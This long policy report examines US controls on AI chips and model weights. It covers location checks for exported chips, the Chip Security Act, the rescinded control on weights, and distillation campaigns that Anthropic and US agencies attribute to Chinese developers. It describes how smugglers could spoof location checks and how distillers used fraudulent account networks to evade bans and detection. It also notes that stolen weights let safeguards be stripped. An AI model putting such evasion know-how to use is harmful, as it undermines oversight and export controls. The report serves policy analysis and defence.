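Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fiber and fast connections to shorten the delay and disguise a chip's location. This could fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one that sets a strict limit on the delay. Even a radio signal traveling in a straight line at the speed of light would need about 25 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shanghai and back.

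The protection fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key. A cheap computer in Singapore could then sign the replies while the real chip ran in Shanghai. An attacker who controls the landmark server could also falsify the times.

The safer test of a chip's location is a quick reply to a landmark server near the declared site. If a chip declared to be in Singapore were actually in Shanghai, a server in Taipei, about 700 kilometers from Shanghai, might get a reply in 10 milliseconds, which would prove that the chip was not in Singapore. But a smuggler who knew about the Taipei server could delay replies to it until they were consistent with a chip in Singapore.

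*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes using several landmark servers together to estimate a chip's position, though indirect routes and congestion make the estimate less precise. The method is still harder to fake than GPS, radio tags or internet addresses, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). But it won't be precise enough for every purpose. Johor in Malaysia is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a response within 5 milliseconds could come from either place.

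A chip that is switched off, offline or still in its crate sends no reply, but the reason is often innocent. The method works best as a filter that clears most chips with little effort and leaves inspectors a shorter list. It also can't detect forbidden rentals, because a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Singapore over the internet.

### Tests and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a basic version for the H100. They estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year.

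They consider the method possible within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. The H100 prototype is good evidence that chips can send the replies, but weaker evidence that the method is secure, because a smuggler would have the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own optional software for monitoring large numbers of chips. It estimates their location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder. The company told Wccftech that the software could show which country a chip was in.

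Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small number, given that BIS had approved Nvidia's sale of almost 580,000 H200s to China alone. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States and would keep checking customer sites after delivery.

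The announcement came the day before Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A requirement for neoclouds would cover a company like Megaspeed, but might not cover one that claims to be buying servers for its own use, as the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Even for neoclouds, the requirement's effect would depend largely on whether Nvidia stops selling to customers whose chips no longer report. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the software helps detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

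### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the March version. The Commerce Secretary would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable. The Secretary could choose among several kinds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists these:

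- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular certifications by an American company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary approves.

The Secretary could apparently satisfy the bill with audits alone, without requiring chips to report their location, although press reports often describe it as a chip-tracking requirement.

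The reporting duty may be just as important. Under the March version, companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be, and when there are signs of tampering. They would get reasonable time to repair a fault first. A chip that stops responding would then lead to a report, which an optional monitoring program can't guarantee.

If the bill became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, the first requirements would be due by December 2027. The original bill allowed only 180 days. The Secretary would have until December 2028 to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them.

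Rehman, who has no legal background, thinks these deadlines are far too long and points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. Rehman also objects that the bill allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. This last complaint is probably the most serious, because an inspector can't draw a proper random sample without a complete list.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers writing regulations, processing licenses, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. It doesn't mention a large new inspection force, so exporters, buyers or outside auditors would presumably do most of the checking.

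The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that the basic method can't work.

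The industry is also divided, and some companies signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters say that location checks would let American companies export more. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, argues that without them BIS must choose between restricting sales broadly and accepting more smuggling. For example, a data center in Malaysia might get a license more quickly if it could keep proving where its chips were. But unless BIS relaxed its licensing in return, the checks would only be an extra burden.

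By early December the Chip Security Act was part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text includes the act and was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected the defense bill to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As of 9 December the act was not law, and its final terms may differ from the March version.

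### Do built-in controls create security holes?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building secret access or remote shutdown into chips. His main point was that a hacker or a hostile government could find and use these features. He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to decrypt messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it.

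China's internet regulator had raised a similar suspicion a few days earlier, when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. It cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims that Nvidia chips could already be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features.

The suspicion had some basis. Reuters reported that Foster's original plan was both to track chips and to stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. The second feature would be an off switch. An attacker who found a way to trigger it could shut down data centers used by hospitals or banks, and a foreign government could reasonably worry that Washington would use it in a dispute.

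A location check doesn't need an off switch. The chip only has to sign a short message, and it can keep working normally if it fails the check. BIS or the seller can then send an inspector, refuse the next license or stop further sales. Nvidia says its own software has "no kill switch", according to a CNBC report carried by Vietnam Star.

This answers the most serious part of Nvidia's objection, but any new software on a chip can contain mistakes, and a database showing where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. Designers can limit both risks by keeping the software small, letting outside experts examine it and recording only each chip's identity and approximate location.

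People also disagree about who should control the feature. Reber accepted optional tools that the owner can switch off, but an owner who wants to smuggle chips will switch them off. One possible compromise is to let owners switch the software off but require them to report it and accept an inspection. Owners would keep control of the machine but could not avoid the check.

No technical design will fully satisfy Beijing, which has its own reasons to favor domestic chips. This matters little for smuggled chips, which nobody should be selling to China anyway. It matters more for licensed H200 sales and for buyers in other countries who don't want to prove to Washington where their equipment is.

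### Chips already sold

Some chips already abroad could get location checks through a software update. Foster told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and the H100 prototype supports this. But Nvidia's own software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. It can still monitor machines with H100s and H200s, but their reported locations would be easier to fake.

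Older chips may also be less secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that the H100's protection against reinstalling old built-in software is good enough, and suggests new chips could be needed. An owner who reinstalled a version with a known flaw might be able to turn off the check or steal the key.

Somebody already running a smuggled H100 in Shanghai has no reason to install the update. BIS and sellers can instead work out which chips are missing. They can ask each past buyer to account for its chips by serial number, through the new software where it works and through random inspections or returns elsewhere. Honest buyers who want more chips or repairs have a reason to cooperate. This won't recover the missing chips, but sales records show who bought them.

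This won't work against a shell company that has closed. The Chip Security Act may not help much with old chips either, since the March version applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. A server already abroad would apparently need a security mechanism only if it moved again or got a new user or use.

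## Controlling model weights and software

BIS can inspect a data center and count its chips because each chip can only be in one place, but a trained model's weights are a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The United States has written only one export control specifically for weights, and never enforced it.

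### Why weights are harder to control than chips

An inspector can see that smuggled servers are missing from a data center, but copying model weights leaves the original file in place. An inspector who finds that file can't tell whether there is a second copy in Shanghai, and copies have no serial numbers.

BIS based its January 2025 control largely on this problem. It argued that if weights are diverted even once, it is hard to stop them from spreading around the world, and that a terrorist group that obtained them could have the model's full abilities permanently. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build in, such as refusing to help design a biological weapon. The rest of a model matters less, because rivals can often read about its design or work it out.

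A leak of model weights is permanent, but the weights have limited value. Whoever has them still needs chips to run them. A terabyte of weights just fits in the memory of a server with eight H200s. That server could handle a small group of users, but a service with millions of users would need thousands of servers. A stolen model also falls behind as developers release better ones.

### The 2025 control on weights

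The AI Diffusion Rule created a new classification number, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. About 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed would perform that many. Training xAI's Grok 4 probably took about five times the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took less than half the threshold and was exempt anyway as an open model.

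BIS used computing power as a rough measure of a model's ability because developers know the figure and it tends to rise with performance. BIS set the limit at 10²⁶ operations because weights below that level were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

The weakness of this measure showed five days after the rule was published, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. R1 was built on DeepSeek V3, which took about a thirtieth of the threshold amount of computation to train.

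The control applied worldwide, but treatment depended on who would receive the weights:

| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States or one of 18 partner countries, operating anywhere except a D:5 country or Macau | No license, if it met security conditions |
| Another recipient in one of the partner countries | License needed, approval likely |
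| Everyone else | License needed, refusal likely |

In one part of its explanation of this policy, BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application", and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's summary repeats that. But BIS's more detailed description, which cites the regulation, applies a presumption of approval to the partners.

An American developer could therefore have stored its best model in its own data center in Singapore, but would probably not have got a license to give a copy to G42 in Abu Dhabi. To use the exemption, the exporter had to make sure that the recipient had specified security measures in place. BIS took these measures from its requirements for approved data centers and gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply, eight months longer than for most of the rule.

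The control also reached models trained abroad. BIS treated a data center as a kind of factory and model weights as its product, so a closed model that a French company trained in Paris on controlled chips would have been subject to US rules. American cloud companies were given a new warning sign, which was a request from a foreign company's US subsidiary to train a model above the threshold. They were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights to its parent company's country.

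### How the control treated open models

BIS left out open models. At the time it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". As examples of the benefits, it cited small research groups that study model safety and small companies that had built leading translation software on open models.

Developers could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of what it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, whichever was higher. If matching the best open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵.

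A closed model was also exempt if training it had taken fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. The reasoning was that nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. The exemption did not depend on who had published the open model, so a strong enough Chinese open model could have exempted American closed models.

This test would have worked badly if Chinese developers became very efficient. Suppose a Chinese open model is as good as an American closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but takes only 5 × 10²⁵ to train. Restricting the American model would no longer protect anything, yet it would stay controlled because the test counts operations. BIS could have avoided this by comparing the models' scores directly.

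### Why BIS removed it

In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS said that the rule would stifle innovation and burden companies, and Kharon reported that it also cited harm to diplomatic relations. These are mostly objections to the worldwide licensing system, and BIS did not explain why weights in particular no longer needed a control.

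BIS sent the replacement to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The stated plan had been to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, so companies could not be sure that the control on weights would be removed.

The November 2026 rule removed the control. BIS presented this as formalizing the May 2025 decision and noted that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so there is no record of how many licenses the control would have required or whether the security conditions would have prevented a theft.

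The same November rule restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent to train models. It is odd to control the means of making a frontier model while dropping the control on the model itself. BIS may have thought that a license requirement would add little because American developers already guard their best weights closely for commercial reasons. That argument is weaker for a developer that wants to store weights in many countries to serve customers faster.

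### What still applies to closed models

Unpublished weights held in the United States are presumably still subject to the EAR, like nearly everything else in the country. Without a classification number of their own, they would normally fall under EAR99, which requires no license for most destinations. Under the current published rules, an American developer could probably sell its weights to an unlisted private company in Shanghai without a license, although selling that company the chips to run them would require one.

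The main exceptions depend on the recipient and the use. A developer needs a license to send weights to most companies on the Entity List, to countries under a broad embargo such as Iran, or to anyone it knows will use them for certain weapons or military intelligence. For now, the Entity List does not cover unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies, because the affiliates rule is suspended.

Developers may face limits that do not appear in the published rules. American Action Forum reported that the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, but BIS did not mention this when it announced the November rule. The government can also impose a license requirement on one company by private letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

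BIS does not count hosting software for foreign users as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this holds only if the users can't download the software and don't receive code, a license key or controlled technology. A Chinese company that sends questions to an American model and gets text back would normally meet these conditions, but if the developer lets it download a customized version of the model, that is a transfer of weights.

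A developer might still export controlled technology if its hosted model gave a foreign user detailed, unpublished instructions for making a controlled chip. It is unclear how BIS would apply its "knowledge" standard to a developer whose model answers millions of questions a day.

Some developers restrict access more than the law requires. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate.

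### Chip designs and design software

Controls on chip technology are much older and firmer than the control on model weights was. A company needs a license to send China the technology for developing or producing chips covered by 3A090, so without one Nvidia can't email the blueprints for those chips to a customer there.

Chip designers also need specialized software, because they cannot place billions of transistors by hand. Since 2022 BIS has controlled software for designing the most advanced type of transistor, gate-all-around. In December 2024 it added controls on other software that companies can use to design advanced AI chips.

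In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told the three main suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and the German company Siemens, that they needed a license to sell it to China, including kinds that had not needed one before. Synopsys stopped sales there and withdrew its financial forecasts. The department lifted the requirement in early July, after the United States and China reached a trade deal that also covered Chinese exports of rare earths.

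The restriction lasted only about six weeks, too short to show much about how a long one would affect Chinese chip design. Its quick removal suggests that the administration was using it at least partly as leverage in negotiations. The restriction also gave Chinese designers a good reason to try domestic software.

A long restriction on chip design software would probably work better than one on model weights. Software customers normally need a license key that expires, which the supplier can refuse to renew, and they depend on updates that match a chip factory's latest process. Pirated copies exist, but they fall out of date and come without technical support. By contrast, someone who has a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer.

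### The exemption for published material

The EAR does not apply to most technology and software that has been made public without limits on further distribution. This exemption covers books, conference papers and files posted on a public website, and it is why open weights need no export license. It is much older than the AI Diffusion Rule and did not depend on it.

Under the exemption, a developer that needs a license to send its weights privately to a company on the Entity List can post the same weights online without one, and the company can download them. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that a government can't keep public information from one reader, and that scientists need to publish without asking permission.

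The exemption may not cover an "open" model if its developer makes users agree not to pass the weights on, because the model may not count as published. Limits on how they use the model are less of a problem, because the test is about distribution.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and from AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

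AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not giving foreign users access through a programming interface. Alibaba would need permission to install such a model in a customer's data center in Jakarta, but not to let the customer use it on Alibaba's servers in China. The American control of 2025 made nearly the same distinction.

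| | US control on weights (2025) | China's draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under it | Computing power used in training | Listed technologies, training data and users |
| Open models | Exempt | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing for open-source exports |
| Access through an interface | Free | Free |
| Status | Removed in November 2026 | Draft, with advance registration already required |

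China's approach targets particular secrets more precisely, but outsiders would find it harder to check. Researchers can estimate how much computing power a model took to train, but they usually can't tell whether its training data included state secrets.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), which quotes a consultant as saying that in most cases a control is not a ban. Companies already have to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

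China's treatment of new open models matters most for the United States. The consultancy Trivium China discusses reported talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that could change how Chinese developers release model weights. Beijing has to weigh security risks against the users and influence Chinese companies gain by giving models away.

### Should the United States control open weights?

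The argument for controlling published weights is that anyone can download them, including the Chinese military. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an early version of Meta's Llama. A developer can't withdraw a published model after someone discovers a dangerous use, or see who is running it.

A control on publishing model weights can only deny China the difference between the American model and the best one already available. The leading open models are now Chinese, so blocking an American model that is worse than Moonshot's latest would deny China nothing. If the American model is four months ahead, a ban might delay China's access to that capability by four months. American developers mostly keep their best models closed anyway, so a control would stop few releases.

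Controls on open models would mainly hurt American developers. A start-up in São Paulo that couldn't download an American model would download a Chinese one and build its products around it. That would undermine the aim of getting the world to use American technology, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models for roughly this reason. American researchers and small companies would also lose access to these models, because a developer can't post a file publicly for Americans only. The developer would have to check every user's identity, and the model would no longer be open.

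A court might also strike down a control. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts might give weights less protection because no person writes or reads them, but any requirement to get a license before publishing still invites a First Amendment challenge.

The case for a control is stronger for models with a specific dangerous ability that no open model has yet, such as designing pathogens. Even a short delay could give governments time to prepare defenses. A general threshold like 10²⁶ operations would be a poor way to identify such models, because a specialized biology model can take far less computing power to train than a chatbot. Before a model's release, BIS would have to test what it can do, and the developer would have to wait for the result.

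The effect of a US control also depends heavily on the Chinese government. If it starts holding back China's best open models, the alternatives to an American release will get worse and a US control would achieve more. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing models close to the frontier, a broad US control would mostly affect whose open models the world uses.

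## Losses through copying, theft and departing staff

American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private, but a rival can still train its own model on those models' answers. It can also steal the weights or the designs behind them, or hire the people who made them. Rivals do this without applying for export licenses, and export law covers only parts of it.

### How answers become training data

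In distillation, a developer trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

To distill someone else's model, a company collects prompts in the areas where it wants to improve, such as fixing bugs in code. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. Then it throws out the bad ones, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student on the rest. The training adjusts the student's weights to minimize

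loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and reply so far)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token in the teacher's reply. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

An outsider gets less training information from each reply than the teacher model's owner would. The owner can see the probability of every possible next token, while an outsider normally sees only the finished text. Developers also hide or summarize much of the reasoning their models write before answering, and that reasoning is especially useful for training.

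A developer can also train its model by trial and error, using a rival's model to score the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that made its model, Claude, score answers against a checklist.

Copying works better for some abilities than for others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style and showed little improvement on tests of factual knowledge and problem-solving.

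Reasoning transfers much better. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train an open model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47 percent on a hard American mathematics competition when trained by trial and error, and 72.6 percent when trained instead on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

The student model still gets its basic knowledge from training on trillions of words, not from distillation. Anthropic also warns that a model's safeguards do not transfer to the student. That is probably true of monitoring systems outside the model, but a student could learn some refusals if the copied replies contain them, and its developer can add more.

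### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 the company sent a House committee a memo saying that people at DeepSeek were getting around its access restrictions. In the memo, which Seetharaman and Arámburo saw for Reuters, OpenAI complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work.

Anthropic published the most detailed numbers in February 2026 and again that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An "exchange" is one prompt and its reply.

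| Chinese developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days |
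| SenseTime | none | no count |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's count for Alibaba grew during the year. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and is the only one with the underlying records. They make the number of separate tasks look larger than it was, because a coding program can go through dozens of exchanges to finish one job. They are also hard to divide among companies, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

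According to Anthropic, Moonshot also passed its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as if they came from its Kimi model. It did this almost 300,000 times in ten days. One of those customers was probably linked to the Chinese military and was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot sent sensitive Chinese data to an American company without the customer knowing.

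Google has been less specific. In a February 2026 report, it described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, but blamed companies and researchers around the world. Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies.

The NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The paper names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI), and calls distillation the "core" of their strategy.

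The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The original R1 dates from January 2025, so only later versions could have used those two models. The agencies also say Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, although OpenAI gives that model away under a license that permits distillation. The agencies may have good secret evidence, but they didn't check the public version carefully.

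When TechInformed reported on Anthropic's February accusations, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly. China's commerce ministry answered the September advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts and stolen payment details to get access.

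### How much has distillation helped?

Nobody outside the Chinese companies has measured distillation's role in China's AI sector. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified it. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with outputs from American models and one without, and compare them. Only the accused companies have the data to do that.

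Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is consistent with DeepSeek's published experiment, which used 800,000 examples. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times as many.

The best counterevidence concerns R1. DeepSeek told the journal *Nature* in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used to train its base model contained some. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't rule out copying but thought other groups' replications showed that copying wasn't needed to explain R1. R1 is only one model, from early 2025, and Chinese developers may depend more on distillation now.

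Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. A rough calculation suggests that the copying itself doesn't take many. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain 151 billion tokens, about 1 percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Training a model of V3's size on them would take:

6 × 37 billion active weights × 151 billion tokens ≈ 3.4 × 10²² operations

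A cluster of 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, could do that in about 31 hours. With longer exchanges, it might take weeks. But the company needs a strong base model first, and training by trial and error takes far more computing power, so Anthropic's argument holds better for those stages.

### Spotting and blocking it

A single distillation prompt can look like an ordinary request for coding help. Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, synchronized timing and thousands of near-identical prompts on one narrow skill. The three agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.

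High volume alone is weak evidence that an account is being used to copy a model. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Few people type that much, but a legitimate company running automated coding software could easily reach that number.

Banning accounts one by one doesn't achieve much, because the resellers that supply them make new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic now tries to work out which organization is behind a group of accounts, and can demand proof of identity.

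Developers can also make the replies less useful for training, for example by showing only a summary of the reasoning. The agencies also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, but an honest customer mistaken for a distiller could then be paying for worse answers without knowing it.

None of this stops a company from buying conversations other people have already had with an AI model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct distillation campaigns. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them.

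### What the law can do about distillation

Violating a developer's terms of service is a breach of contract, but an American company would have trouble collecting damages from a firm in Beijing that used false names. Copyright is also a weak basis for a claim, because US law protects only works with human authors. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that the main computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against campaigns on this scale.

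Export law doesn't help much either, because BIS doesn't treat ordinary use of a hosted model as an export. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but it still ran the campaign Anthropic reported in mid-2026. A listing can still serve as a punishment, because it makes chips and other American goods harder for a company to get.

Congress has considered a more direct remedy, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which would protect closed, American-owned models. The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of the companies responsible, and would authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The next day the White House issued a memorandum on foreign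 distillation.

The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but thinks its definition of the offense relies too heavily on terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change whenever they like. A definition based on fraud, such as the use of false identities or stolen payment cards, would fit the conduct Anthropic describes without covering ordinary customers.

### How well developers guard the weights

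Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model without training it. The most widely used scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. The scale has five levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
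| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that companies would probably need government help to do so. The machines holding the weights would have to be almost completely isolated, which is hard to do while serving millions of customers.

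Developers say more about their security goals than about the security level they have reached. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protections comparable to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic announced a stricter security standard in May 2025, aimed at criminals and most other outside attackers. It did not cover the most capable state attackers or insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights, so the standard as described then fell short of SL3 on insiders. Without outside audits against the same scale, nobody can reliably compare the companies.

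The budgets in the table may also be out of date, because Nevo and colleagues wrote before AI could do much of a hacker's work. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who used AI to go from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If AI lets a criminal gang attack like a state agency, SL3 will offer less protection than intended.

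### Weights in partner countries

The administration's export deals could put American models in data centers in the Gulf and elsewhere, which would make service faster for local customers but add sites to guard. A thief who copies the weights from any one site gets the complete model, while a thief who steals chips gets only those chips. If each of ten sites had a 1 percent chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be nearly 10 percent.

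Each site also has its own technicians, guards and contractors, and a host government that may be able to order them to cooperate. Different safeguards deal with different parts of the risk:

- **Encrypting stored files** protects against someone who walks off with a drive. It does nothing once the file is unlocked in a chip's memory.
- **Confidential computing** keeps the data protected while the chip is using it. The machine must prove that it is running approved software before it receives the key, and the developer can keep the keys in the United States.
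- **Limits on outgoing data** slow a thief who has broken in over the network. At 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than nine days instead of minutes.
- **Vetting the operator and its staff** deals with bribery and physical tampering. Requiring two people to approve sensitive work also helps, since a thief then has to recruit both.

Confidential computing is weakest against the people who run the data center. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access attaches a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. The researchers used it to extract secret keys and make machines appear trustworthy when they were not. A developer therefore shouldn't put the weights of its best models in a data center whose operator it doesn't trust, however good the encryption is.

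A developer can also keep its newest model at home and place only older or smaller ones abroad. Customers there would get a somewhat worse or slower service, but the developer would lose much less if a model were stolen.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-known theft of AI secrets involved documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He uploaded more than 1,000 files, according to a later indictment.

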